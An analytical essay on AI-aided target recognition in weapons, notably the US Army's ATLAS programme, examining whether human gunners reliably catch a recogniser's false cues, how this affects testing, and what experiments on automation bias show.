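A designer could reach one wrong engagement without an operator by raising the recogniser's decision threshold, but this would lose many more targets. If scores follow the bell curves of signal detection theory, this recogniser has a sensitivity of about 2.9. Raising its threshold until the false-alarm probability falls from 0.05 to 0.001 would cut the detection probability from 0.9 to about 0.43. It would then find 4 targets, instead of the 8 or 9 that the careful operator engages. An automatic system would need a sensitivity of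 about 4.1 to match that operator on both targets engaged and wrong engagements. Real scores rarely follow bell curves so far from the average, so the exact figures are unreliable. The example still shows how a recogniser that would be useless alone could be valuable in an operator's sight.

### Sixty trials instead of three thousand

The operator can also reduce the amount of testing, at least on paper. Suppose that an army will tolerate no more than 0.001 wrong engagements per non-target. Testers show a recogniser $n$ independent non-targets, and it raises no false alarm on any of them. If its true false-alarm probability were $p$, the chance of such a clean result would be $(1-p)^n$. Once that chance is below 5%, the testers can be 95% confident that the true probability is lower than $p$. They therefore need

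$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

For an automatic system, $p$ is 0.001, so the testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. For an aided system, the 0.001 limit applies to the product of the recogniser's false-alarm probability and the operator's acceptance rate. If the operator accepts 2% of false cues, the recogniser's false-alarm probability can be as high as 0.05, because 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. The testers then need about 60 trials without a failure to show that it is below 0.05.

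A recogniser that is only just good enough would usually fail either test. If its true false-alarm probability were exactly 0.05, it would have a 5% chance of completing 60 trials without a false alarm. Testers could get the same confidence from a longer test that allows some errors, such as one false alarm in 93 trials or two in 124. The automatic system's test would grow in the same proportion, so having an operator would still make the test about 50 times shorter.

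This saving depends on operators accepting no more than 2% of the false cues that this recogniser produces. If they accept 20%, the recogniser's false-alarm probability has to be below 0.005, which takes about 600 clean trials to show. If they accept 50%, it takes about 1,500.

An acceptance rate measured with one recogniser may not apply to another. Suppose that four-fifths of a recogniser's false cues are bushes, which gunners always reject, and the rest are tractors, which they accept 10% of the time, so they accept 2% of false cues overall. Engineers then stop the software from marking bushes. Its false-alarm probability falls from 0.05 to 0.01, but the gunners now accept 10% of its false cues, so wrong engagements stay at 0.001 per non-target. Anyone who multiplied the new false-alarm probability by the old acceptance rate would wrongly expect an 80% reduction in wrong engagements.

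Test conditions also matter. John Graybeal, an engineering psychologist who tests displays for the Army, explained in an article republished by MilitarySpot that his team limits how many images it shows soldiers so that fatigue doesn't lower their scores. This makes sense for comparing two displays, but a 2% acceptance rate obtained this way would describe rested soldiers.

Proving the 2% could also use up much of the saving. By the same formula, operators would have to reject about 150 false cues in a row. A recogniser that raises a false alarm on one non-target in 20 would have to examine about 3,000 non-targets to produce that many. Software could do most of that work on recorded images, with operators seeing only the 150 cues, so it would still be cheaper than 3,000 trials with people. But the testers would need a varied collection of 3,000 non-targets, which is often the expensive part.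 The 60-trial figure is therefore right only for an army that already has good evidence of how often its operators accept this recogniser's false cues.

### ATLAS, from notice to prototype

The US Army's ATLAS programme tried to put these arguments into practice in an armoured vehicle. In early 2019 the Army published a notice asking companies and academics for ideas to help ground vehicles "acquire, identify, and engage targets at least 3X faster than the current manual process", as quoted in Defense One's *US Military Changing ‘Killing Machine’ Robo-tank Program After Controversy* (2019). ATLAS then stood for Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System. The news site Quartz reported the notice under a headline about tanks becoming "AI-powered killing machines", and the story caused alarm.

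One Army official told Defense One that the wording did not mean "we're putting the machine in a position to kill anybody". Another said that the Office of the Secretary of Defense had suggested changes. The Army then added a paragraph, reproduced in Quartz's *When is a killer robot tank not a killer robot tank?*, in which it stated that the programme remained subject to Directive 3000.09, that the notice did not change Pentagon policy, and that all uses of AI in the programme would be checked against legal and ethical standards. Gizmodo's *U.S. Army Assures Public That Robot Tank System Adheres to AI Murder* called the addition a disclaimer. The Army apparently left the original wording unchanged.

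Officials promised in interviews that a gunner would approve each shot, but the new paragraph did not include that promise. Bob Stephan, the project officer, told Breaking Defense that the gun could not fire unless a soldier pressed a palm switch. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and the programme's best-known critic, replied that the Army could easily remove the approval step later. By October 2020 the Army had changed "Automated" in the programme's name to "Aided" (Thompson, 2020, *The Advanced Targeting and Lethality Aided System (ATLAS)*).

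That month the Army showed reporters a prototype at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. C4ISRNET's *How the Army plans to revolutionize tanks with artificial intelligence* (2020) describes how it worked:

1. A rotating infrared sensor on the turret scanned the surroundings, and a learned recogniser picked out possible threats.
2. Pictures of these objects appeared down the left side of a touchscreen.
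3. The gunner touched one, and the turret swung the gun onto it.
4. The fire-control system recommended ammunition and a single shot or a burst.
5. The gunner accepted the settings and fired, changed them, or disengaged.

The gunner therefore made two decisions about each object. The gunner made the first from a small picture that the recogniser had chosen. Before the second, the gunner could study the object through the gun's sight, which Breaking Defense calls the most detailed close-up sensor available. This second look is the design's best feature if the gunner is to serve as a check, because it provides information beyond the image that triggered the cue. Dawne Deaver, who led the project at the Army's C5ISR Center (its laboratory for sensors and communications), told C4ISRNET that soldiers would "always make the final decision of whether or not the target is a threat".

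The length of the second look is less clear. In a video, the Army claimed that an operator could engage three targets in the time one now takes. Much of the gain could come from faster searching, aiming and ammunition selection, which would leave the gunner as long as before to study the object, or it could come from a shorter look. Officials declined to say how much faster ATLAS was than a traditional crew, so the claim doesn't show which explanation is right.

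*The U.S. Army's Powerful Target Detection System Will Change Warfare*, published in The National Interest, reports that General John Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, described a system that could identify targets with 98% accuracy. He was more cautious in the words it quotes, saying that 98% accuracy was "not unimaginable" if engineers had the right data and trained the algorithm properly. The article compares this figure with the standard when Murray was a gunner, when soldiers often got that job if they could identify close to 70% of the vehicles on a set of flashcards.

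The comparison is not very informative, because nothing suggests that the gunners and the software took the same test. It is also unclear what "98% accuracy" measures. In the 1,000-object example, a recogniser that never reported anything would classify 99% of the objects correctly. One that classified 98% of the targets and 98% of the non-targets correctly would produce roughly 20 false cues and 10 true ones. That would be a good recogniser for a sight, but two-thirds of its cues would be wrong, and the Army would still need to know how many of the false cues gunners accept.

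According to Breaking Defense (2020), 44 soldiers had tried the system by late October 2020, none of them with live ammunition. Most had used a virtual-reality version. The Army was collecting their views on the interface, and their comments improved the design. In an Army report quoted by The National Interest, Graybeal said that when soldiers touched a picture and the view jumped to the new object, they could easily lose track of where they had been searching. The engineers then added a way to return to the previous view. This supports the argument for giving aids to soldiers early, but the early trials were not designed to study wrong engagements, and this feedback provides no evidence about them.

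Officials expected a live-fire demonstration soon afterwards, followed by a decision from senior leaders. Two years later ATLAS was still a prototype. The EurAsian Times, relying on Army photo captions, reported that soldiers and engineers tested it on an M1 Abrams tank in November 2022 at Project Convergence, a large Army experiment in California. In August 2025 the head of a related programme said that aided target recognition "has not yet been fielded". He may have meant only on small drones, but if he meant across the Army, keeping a gunner in charge had not been enough to get ATLAS into service more than six years after the notice.

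### Programmes in 2025 and 2026

That remark came from Mathew Wilson, who leads the C5ISR Center's work on putting aided recognition into small drones for infantry squads. Lafontaine (2025), in *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS*, describes a trial in which a drone took off, flew to an area, searched it and sent back possible targets without further human help. The cues appeared on a device squads already carry. Sergeant Brian Ward, a squad leader in the trial, liked being able to choose which target "to nominate and call for engagement". ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones* reports that the Army has since tested the software with an operational unit and plans a live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona.

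Some arguments for cueing are weaker in this trial than in a tank. Forward observers could search beyond their line of sight, so an observer who doubted a cue couldn't look at the object directly. The observer could take over the drone or watch the video, but would still rely on the same camera as the recogniser.

The 4th Infantry Division has been adapting recognisers even faster. Its commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, said that soldiers had spent a week training models on "hulks", the old vehicles the Army uses as range targets, according to Breaking Defense's *‘That’s a tank’* (2025). The software could identify one target, and the division hoped that it would learn to distinguish several. Advocates of early use can fairly cite that speed. But the choice of training data also shows why the acceptance rate has to be measured for the recogniser in question. A model that has learned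 to label wrecks as tanks may mark wrecks in battle, and a gunner who sees a tank-shaped object in the box could find that mistake hard to catch.

Another programme aims to put aided recognition on guns. In May 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, was seeking prototypes to help troops shoot down small drones. Military Times' *Pentagon turns to AI targeting to help troops shoot drones* (2026) reports that the project starts with the remote-controlled turrets on many military vehicles and later extends to soldiers' firearms. The project requires a human in the loop, and the unit warned that it would disqualify any company whose product broke the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. Prototypes must "demonstrably improve" on what current turrets can do, which is the comparison with unaided crews that advocates favour.

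Cueing is easier to justify against drones in one respect, because an operator who mistakes a bird for a drone will usually waste only ammunition. But drones also leave little time to check. The turret must detect targets more than 600 metres away and cope with drones flying at 30 metres per second. At that speed, a drone detected at 600 metres would be 100 metres away about 17 seconds later, and the operator must look, decide and fire before then. The project also has a secondary focus on vehicles and "man-sized targets", for which a false cue could lead to someone's death. An operator who has learned to accept cues quickly against drones would need to check much more carefully when the same turret marks a person.

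## The case that the burden only moves to the operator

An army that cuts its test of a recogniser from 3,000 trials to 60 can do so only if its operators accept no more than 2% of the false cues. Critics of human oversight don't dispute that arithmetic. They doubt that anyone has established the 2%. No single author sets out the whole objection, but assembled from several of them it has three premises and a conclusion:

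1. If a recogniser is too weak to fire on its own, the weapon is acceptably safe only if its operators reject most of the false cues.
2. Before fielding a weapon, militaries seldom measure how often operators do this with that recogniser and in the conditions of use.
3. Operators get worse at rejecting false cues as the recogniser improves, because wrong cues become rare.
4. An army that demands less proof of the recogniser because an operator is present has therefore moved the unproved part of its safety claim from the software to a person.

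The weapon almost certainly depends on operators rejecting false cues. Outsiders can't easily tell whether militaries measure how well operators do this, because armies publish few test results. In the early ATLAS trials, at least, the Army was collecting soldiers' views on the interface, which don't show how well soldiers reject false cues.

Those two premises are enough for the conclusion. The further claim that operators get worse as the software gets better matters because it implies that waiting for better software won't solve the problem. Suppose that a recogniser marks 5% of 990 non-targets and that gunners accept 2% of these false cues, which gives about one wrong engagement. The software is then improved until it marks only 0.1% of non-targets. With ten real targets in the scene, about nine cues in ten are now right. The gunners learn this, relax, and begin to accept half of the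 false cues. Wrong engagements fall from about 1 to about 0.5, so the weapon is safer than it was. But an army that still assumed a 2% acceptance rate would expect only 0.02 wrong engagements, when the true figure is 25 times higher.

A smaller improvement could leave the army worse off. If the software's false alarms fell only to 1% and the gunners' acceptance rate rose to 20%, wrong engagements would double.

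Better software also makes operators harder to test, because it produces fewer false cues. A recogniser that marks one non-target in a thousand as a target has to examine about 150,000 non-targets to produce 150 false cues. Testers could plant false cues instead, but operators who see many of them in a test may be more alert than they will be in service.

Writers who object to human oversight tend to conflate three complaints: that operators are unreliable, that people blame them unfairly, and that their presence excuses poor testing. Each could be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

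### Whether operators can do the checking

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic text on unreliable operators, is about factories and power plants. It describes designers who see the operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks that the designers couldn't work out how to automate, often with little support for doing them. Bainbridge calls what is left "an arbitrary collection of tasks".

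One of those tasks is to check the automation. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argues that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". The plant's owners installed the computer because it controls the process better than a person, but they then ask a person to make sure it is working properly. If the computer uses more factors than the operator can, and works faster, the operator can't follow its calculations in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. And if the owners installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should override the computer's decision.

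Attention is also a problem. Bainbridge cites experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1950 as evidence that even highly motivated people can't keep an effective watch on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Operators also stop monitoring a system properly once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

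This fits a gun sight only in part. If the recogniser is as poor at telling vehicles apart as the Army's early ones, the gunner is better at the task and can sensibly be asked to check it. A sight that raises dozens of false cues also gives the gunner frequent events to attend to. Bainbridge allows for such cases, noting that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice at thinking about the process.

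A bad aid can also add to the operator's work. Bainbridge mentions a study by Arye Ephrath in which a system performed worse with computer aiding, because operators made the decisions anyway and had to check the computer as well. Her description of the operator's task as impossible fits better as recognisers improve. If the software could tell tanks from trucks more accurately than the gunner, a gunner who overruled it based on the same image would usually be wrong.

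A loss of skill would take longer to appear. Bainbridge observed that many automated plants of her day relied on operators who had learned to run the process by hand, and that later generations would not have this knowledge. The first gunners to use an aided sight will have learned to find vehicles without one. Their successors may not have, unless the Army keeps up its unaided training, as the ATLAS engineers said it would. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because operators rarely have to step in. For a weapon, some of the money saved on software tests would then have to be spent on training.

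Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997) supplied the standard names for the ways people misjudge an aid. "Misuse" is overreliance, which leads operators to stop monitoring and biases their decisions towards what the machine recommends. A gunner who accepts a box without looking is misusing the sight. "Disuse" is neglecting an aid that would have helped, as a gunner may do by switching off the sight after too many false alarms. Designers and managers commit "abuse" when they automate a function without due regard for human performance and leave the operator whatever the automation doesn't do. This is the same complaint Bainbridge made, and it places the fault with the people who chose the design.

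The US Army has long known that operators often under-use automated aids and often over-rely on them. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), which the Army's research laboratory published 18 years before the ATLAS notice, begins from this finding.

Parasuraman and Riley also found that trust, workload and risk all affect whether people use automation, but that these factors interact and individuals differ so much that it is hard to predict what any one person will do. This weakens a safety claim that rests on one acceptance rate. An average of 2% could describe 20 gunners who each accept 2% of false cues, or 19 who reject every false cue and one who accepts 40% of them. That one gunner's vehicle would be far more dangerous than the average suggests.

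The best reply is that a check doesn't have to be reliable to be useful. If every cue would otherwise lead to a shot, a gunner who accepts half of the false ones still prevents half of the wrong engagements. To defeat this reply, critics would have to show that operators accept nearly everything, and neither Bainbridge nor Parasuraman and Riley claim that. (What operators accept in experiments is a matter for the next section.)

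I think this reply is correct, but it only compares the aided gunner with a recogniser that fires alone, and armies already have gunners without aids. If an unaided crew would wrongly engage one object in some area, and the same crew with a sight that shows many false cues would wrongly engage ten, then the aid has made the crew more dangerous, even if the crew rejected 80% of the false cues.

A second reply is that critics look at only one side of human variability. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a recent counterpart to *Ironies of Automation*, argues that the discipline tends to treat variable human performance as a liability, even though few of its own solutions would work without that variability. A gunner might notice people waving from the vehicle in the box, even though no procedure mentions waving. If so, tests will understate what gunners contribute, because testers can include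 only the surprises they thought of. But an army can't put a number on a benefit that no test can capture, and it needs a number to justify accepting a weaker recogniser on the grounds that a gunner is there.

Bainbridge is less pessimistic than her phrase about an impossible task suggests. She recommends alarms, simulator practice and short periods of manual control, and concludes that people without time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers". For failures that develop within a few seconds, she thinks the automatic response itself must be reliable, whatever that costs. If it cannot be made reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thinks the plant should not be built. By that standard, a weaker recogniser could be justified if the gunner has half a minute to study an object, but not if the gunner has only two seconds.

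### Whether people blame the operator for the system's failures

Elish (2019), an anthropologist, argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system has an accident, the nearest operator often takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

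One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the pumps that could have prevented the damage. Headlines blamed human error. The presidential commission found systemic problems and recommended better design for human operators, but it wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

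Elish's discussion of Air France Flight 447 bears more directly on assurance. The plane crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they pulled the nose up when they needed to push it down. Elish explains that under American certification guidance, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Regulators certify it as software, but in practice it works as a combination of software, hardware and people, and no certificate covers the interaction between them. If an accident arises from that interaction, the pilot is therefore the only component that can be judged to have malfunctioned.

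An aided gun sight could easily end up with the same gap. Suppose its specification allows the recogniser to mark 5% of non-targets, on the assumption that gunners will reject them. If the recogniser then marks a bus and the gunner fires, the recogniser has still met its specification. Only the gunner has failed, and nobody specified or measured the gunner's performance.

Paul Scharre's suggestion that soldiers will check more carefully if they expect a court-martial looks weaker in this light. The threat can help only with errors that a careful gunner could have caught. If the gunner saw only the image that fooled the software, for two seconds, the threat of punishment wouldn't have made it easier to tell the bus from a tank. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly argues that many failures of human oversight are outside the human's control, and that British and EU rules should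 take this into account when assigning responsibility and avoid "scapegoating".

There are several replies to this argument, some of them from Elish. She accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, since machines can't answer to society. She also describes the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The public blamed the computer and its manufacturer rather than the operators, partly because investigators had spent months on the causes before the story became widely known. So operators don't always take the blame, and a careful inquiry can affect who does.

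A defender of aided weapons could add that a gunner can usually decline to shoot, whereas the Air France pilots had to do something because their aircraft was falling. An army can fairly expect a soldier who isn't sure what is in the box to wait. This argument works well for an ambush planned over several minutes, but not when waiting may get the crew killed, which is also when gunners have the least time to check.

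But even if Elish is entirely right about blame, that doesn't show the weapon is unsafe. She notes that automation has made flying much safer, so a system can treat its operators unfairly and still have an excellent safety record. Assigning blame more fairly wouldn't fix a bad sight either. A recogniser that marks buses as targets would keep doing so even if the Army court-martialled the programme manager instead of the gunner.

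Blame affects assurance indirectly, through what an army learns. If an inquiry ends once it has found "gunner error", nobody asks why the software marked the bus, how often it does so, or how many other gunners would have fired. The army then loses some of the best evidence it could get about how gunner and software perform together, and the next version of the software may have the same fault.

### Whether the operator's presence excuses poor testing

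The most important objection for assurance concerns institutions. Green (2021) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and found that people mostly cannot provide the oversight required. By relying on that oversight, the policies legitimise algorithms that agencies should have fixed or rejected. Vendors and agencies can blame the human when something goes wrong.

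He proposes moving the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide empirical evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review this justification through democratic channels and approve or reject it. An army could adopt the requirement for evidence fairly easily. Public approval is harder to imagine for a gun sight, because publishing the error rates would show an enemy how to fool it.

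Green's survey covers government algorithms in general, so it contains little about weapons. On paper, American weapons policy already provides for part of the evidence he wants, since Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing even if an operator selects the targets. But the directive doesn't require testers to report how often operators accept false cues, so a programme could run a realistic exercise without measuring this.

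Militaries may also be unclear about what the operator is there to do. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) sorts the possible roles into nine kinds, including correcting errors, being accountable, adding friction to a process that would otherwise run too fast, and simply being a "warm body". These roles call for different evidence. If the gunner is there to be accountable, the army needs to show only that an identifiable soldier made the decision. If the gunner is there to correct errors, it needs an acceptance rate. A programme can meet the first requirement without any evidence on the second. Adding friction, meanwhile, seems at odds with the purpose of a sight meant to speed up engagements.

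Crootof and colleagues, who are law professors, call the reasoning for including a human the MABA-MABA trap, after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", which go back to a 1951 study of air traffic control by Paul Fitts. The reasoning is that machines are fast and consistent while people improvise and understand context, so a combination should have the strengths of both. The case for aided recognition rests on much the same list. Crootof and colleagues grant that there is some truth in this, but they object that a person and a machine together form a new system, with problems that nobody can predict by looking at each separately.

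Critics of autonomous weapons have long argued that an operator's control can be merely nominal. In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous if human supervision of it was too limited to matter. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), a study of air defence systems, Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts set three conditions for meaningful control: operators must understand how the system selects targets and where it is weak, understand the situation around them, and be able to scrutinise the system's choices instead of trusting them by default. The third condition is close to what an acceptance rate measures, although gunners could score well even if they had bad reasons for rejecting the cues they were right to reject.

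The natural reply is that every safeguard needs assurance. If engineers added a second sensor to confirm what the first one found, they would have to test the second sensor too, but nobody would reject it because it "only moves the burden". Two mediocre sensors and a test of the pair would often cost less than one excellent sensor. On this view, the critics have shown that an operator needs assurance like any other component, which is little reason to do without one.

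Most of the critics could agree. Crootof and colleagues take no position on whether people or algorithms should decide. They want regulators to govern the whole system, as they say regulators already do for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. Green wouldn't simply remove human oversight, and he treats how far better design could improve it as an open empirical question. These critics object to counting the operator as a safeguard without a test that anyone would demand of a sensor. A programme can answer that objection by doing the test, but not by pointing out that the gunner pulls the trigger.

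### What each side needs to be true

The claim that the burden only moves means that proving the operator's performance takes about as much work as the army saved on the recogniser. Skipping the operator's test leaves a gap in the army's evidence, but it doesn't establish this claim, because the army might be able to fill the gap with little work.

The critics are right about a given weapon if:

- the army accepted a weaker recogniser because of the operator, but has no measured acceptance rate for that recogniser in realistic conditions;
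- operators accept false cues much more often in service than the safety claim assumes, or differ so much that one figure can't describe them;
- the objects that fool the software tend to fool the operator as well;
- testing operators, training them and testing them again after each software update costs about as much as proving that the recogniser could act alone.

The advocates are right if:

- operators have time to study each object, and some source of information besides the image that produced the cue;
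- tired and hurried crews reject enough false cues, and still do so after months with a recogniser that is usually right;
- aided crews make no more wrong engagements than crews without the aid;
- the army can establish all this for less than the cost of proving the recogniser alone, and keeps the weapon to the conditions in which it did so.

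## Whether operators catch wrong cues in experiments

In experiments, people reject most of the wrong advice that recognition software gives them. The figures closest to an acceptance rate range from about 8% to about 30%, depending on the task and on what the researchers counted. These results support the claim that a human check can prevent most wrong engagements, but an army that assumed people accept only 2% of wrong advice would be more optimistic than any of them.

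### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

The best recent evidence on military participants comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), a survey experiment that compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or to an enemy by checking the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person identified ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some features obscured. In most rounds, a supposed teammate, either an AI or a human analyst, then offered an opinion, and the participant could keep or change the first answer. The researchers randomized whether this advice was right, so it was wrong about half the time.

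In the easier rounds, participants could find the right answer by looking carefully. When the AI was wrong in these rounds, cadets switched to its answer 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and members of the public 18.2%. Both figures are estimates from a statistical model that adjusts for differences such as age and practice scores. Kahn and colleagues also report lower figures of 3.9% and 9.0%, but these seem to include the trials in which the AI was right.

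Even the higher figures understate how often people ended up agreeing with a wrong AI. The study counts participants as misled only if they change their answer, which leaves out those who had already misidentified the aircraft and accepted the AI's wrong advice because it agreed with them. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right. If they did equally well in the easier rounds, then in 100 trials with wrong advice they would have started with 23 wrong answers and switched to a wrong answer in about 8 more, ending up in agreement with the AI in about 31. For the public, who got only 52% of the practice rounds right, the same calculation gives about 66.

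Most of these errors would have happened without the AI, so they shouldn't be attributed to automation bias. They still matter for a weapon, because the gunner is there to catch the recogniser's mistakes and can't do so when making the same mistakes independently.

The study's figures for "algorithm aversion", the rejection of correct advice, have a similar problem. Kahn and colleagues report 44% for the cadets and 45% for the public. Judging by the number of trials, these figures seem to include people whose first answer already matched the AI's correct advice and who therefore had no reason to switch. If so, the figures don't show that cadets would ignore nearly half of a sight's correct cues.

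Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing, although it was wrong equally often in both cases. Kahn and colleagues see the difference in switching as well-calibrated trust, which is fair, since the cadets had little other information to judge the adviser by. If gunners react the same way, telling them that a recogniser has passed its tests will make them more willing to accept its cues, even in conditions the tests did not cover.

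It is unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may have helped, but they say their study can't prove it. In their model, background in AI did not predict whether someone would follow wrong advice. The two surveys were also three years apart, and the cadets were volunteers who received a little course credit.

The public sample came from a larger survey of 9,000 adults. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the aircraft task to people in nine countries and found that those with a little knowledge of AI relied on it most. The estimated probability of switching answers after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. These figures include switches to the right answer, so they measure deference to the AI rather than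 error.

People in the larger survey also switched more often in the harder rounds, and less often if they had done well during practice. A gunner who behaved the same way would defer most to the recogniser when the image was poor, which is often when the recogniser is least reliable.

### Finding a missile launcher on radar images

The aircraft task tests whether people follow a label. A gun sight also directs the eye to a place in a scene, which an older experiment tested more directly. *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) describes how 12 observers at the US Air Force's Armstrong Laboratory were asked to find a Scud missile launcher in images from a fighter's radar. Every image contained the launcher, a truck and a communications van. Each observer saw 180 images both with four boxes drawn by cueing software and without them.

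On average, observers found the launcher in 79% of the images with or without the boxes, and correct answers took about five and a half seconds either way. But observers were more confident with the boxes, at 4.4 out of 6 instead of 4.1. See and colleagues regard this as a benefit, because an operator who trusts their own work is preferable to an equally accurate one who doesn't. It looks more like a warning if the operator's job is to catch the software's errors, since the observers became surer without becoming more accurate.

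The averages conceal large differences between scenes and between good and bad cues. This table shows how often the observers found the launcher:

| Terrain | No boxes | All four boxes wrong | Boxes on launcher and truck | Boxes on all three vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 95% | 100% | 95% | 86% |
| Beside a treeline | 80% | 61% | 91% | 96% |
| Scattered trees and bushes | 63% | 51% | 53% | 82% |
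| All terrain | 79% | 71% | 80% | 88% |

When all four boxes were wrong, the observers still found the launcher 71% of the time, so they accepted a wrong box at most 29% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because some may have chosen an unmarked object. On open ground, the wrong boxes misled none of the observers. Among scattered trees and bushes, the observers failed to find the launcher about half the time, and their correct answers took 14.5 seconds, compared with 8.6 seconds without boxes. An army that tested its operators on open ground would therefore learn very little about how they would perform among trees and bushes.

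See and colleagues conclude that an aid whose cues are all false is worse than no aid, which is plausible, but their comparison doesn't establish it. They compared people's results on the images where the software missed every vehicle with the unaided average for all 180 images. If the software missed the vehicles because those images were difficult, people would have done worse on them even without the boxes. The same problem affects the good result in the last column, because the images where the software found all three vehicles may have been easier. Comparing each set of images with the same images shown without boxes would separate the effect of the cues from the effect of difficulty.

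The task was also easier than a gunner's because the observers knew that a launcher was always present and only had to choose the best candidate. A gunner who sees four boxes on an empty hillside has to reject all of them, and the experiment can't show how often people would do so.

### Aids that made people more accurate

Most of the earlier studies that See and colleagues review found that aids helped. In a 1986 radar experiment by Jauer and colleagues, operators working alone acquired the target with a probability of 0.67. This did not change with an aid that produced three false alarms per image, but it rose to 0.90 with one false alarm per image and to 0.93 with none. Fulkerson found something similar in 1980 with an aid that always marked the real target and added one, four or eight false cues. Only the version with one false cue clearly improved on working without an aid.

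In several studies, people had to name the class of a ship in an infrared image, with an aid that suggested one of seven classes. Weisgerber and Savage found in 1990 that the aid improved people's performance even when it was right only half the time. In 1991, Kibbe and Weisgerber repeated the task with time limits of two to eight seconds. Aids that were right 70% or 90% of the time significantly improved accuracy, and the time limit did not affect it. Adams found that the aid helped most when it was right 90% of the time and the image was badly distorted, which is when a gunner would most want help.

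Entin, Entin and Serfaty had people look for targets among silhouettes in a distorted scene, with an aid that marked 90% of the targets and either 10% or 40% of the other objects. People detected targets better with either version than without an aid. Of the three displays tested, the one that listed the three target types that best matched each marked object produced the best results with the more accurate aid and the worst with the less accurate one. In a follow-up with a different display, aided participants were again more accurate than unaided ones, but took about 25% longer to decide.

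As a rule of thumb, See and colleagues conclude from these studies that an aid tends to help if it finds at least 70% of targets and raises no more than four false alarms per image. Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon reviewed a wider set of experiments in 2007 and found that an aid is worse than none if its reliability is below roughly 70%. Neither rule is easy to apply to a gun sight, because targets tend to be common in such experiments, making up about half the objects in the silhouette study. The recogniser in the thousand-object example found 90% of the targets but still produced more than five false cues for each true one.

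These results show that people with an aid can outperform people without one, but not that they catch the aid's mistakes. Suppose an operator working alone identifies 60% of ships correctly and then gets an aid that is right 90% of the time. The operator would improve to 90% by copying the aid every time, without catching any of its errors.

A programme that reported only the improvement could therefore mistake operators who copy the aid for operators who check it. If operators copy the aid, the weapon makes the same mistakes the recogniser would have made alone, so having an operator is no reason for the army to accept a weaker recogniser.

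### When the software and the operator make the same mistake

A human check is most useful when the operator can easily identify the objects that fool the recogniser. Often the operator can't, because both see the same degraded image. If haze has blurred a truck's outline until it resembles a tank's, neither has the information needed to distinguish the two. A learned recogniser may also make the same mistakes as the operator if the people who labelled its training images made them.

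Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the recogniser marks a particular non-target $x$, and $a(x)$ the probability that an operator looking at $x$ takes it for a target. If the cue itself doesn't influence the operator, the average probability of a wrong engagement per non-target is

$$\overline{pa} = \bar{p}\,\bar{a} + \mathrm{Cov}(p, a)$$

The first term is what a planner gets by multiplying the two average error rates. The second is the covariance, which is positive if the objects that fool the recogniser also tend to fool the operator. It can be much larger than the first term, as in this invented example with 1,000 non-targets:

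| Type of object | Number | Recogniser marks | Operator would accept | Wrong engagements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bushes and rocks | 950 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.05 |
| Wrecked vehicles | 50 | 80% | 30% | 12 |

The recogniser marks about 5% of all non-targets, and the operator would mistake about 2% of all non-targets for targets. Multiplying these rates gives one wrong engagement, but the true number is 12. The operator accepts 24% of the false cues because of the wrecks, which account for nearly all the wrong engagements. To detect this, testers would have to show operators the objects this recogniser had marked, not a random selection of non-targets.

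In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of face photographs that four commercial algorithms had wrongly matched as the same person, along with some true matches. Each volunteer judged nine false matches and three true ones, all from one algorithm, without being told the algorithm's decision. The photographs were sharp and well lit, so poor image quality can't explain the mistakes.

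The volunteers caught most of the false matches, but they missed a larger share of those that would pass a stricter threshold. Face recognition algorithms score how similar two faces are and, like target recognisers, apply a threshold to the score. Volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches that scored just high enough to pass a fairly lenient threshold, and 21% of those that passed one about a hundred times stricter. Pairs of faces that the algorithms scored as more similar also looked more alike to people.

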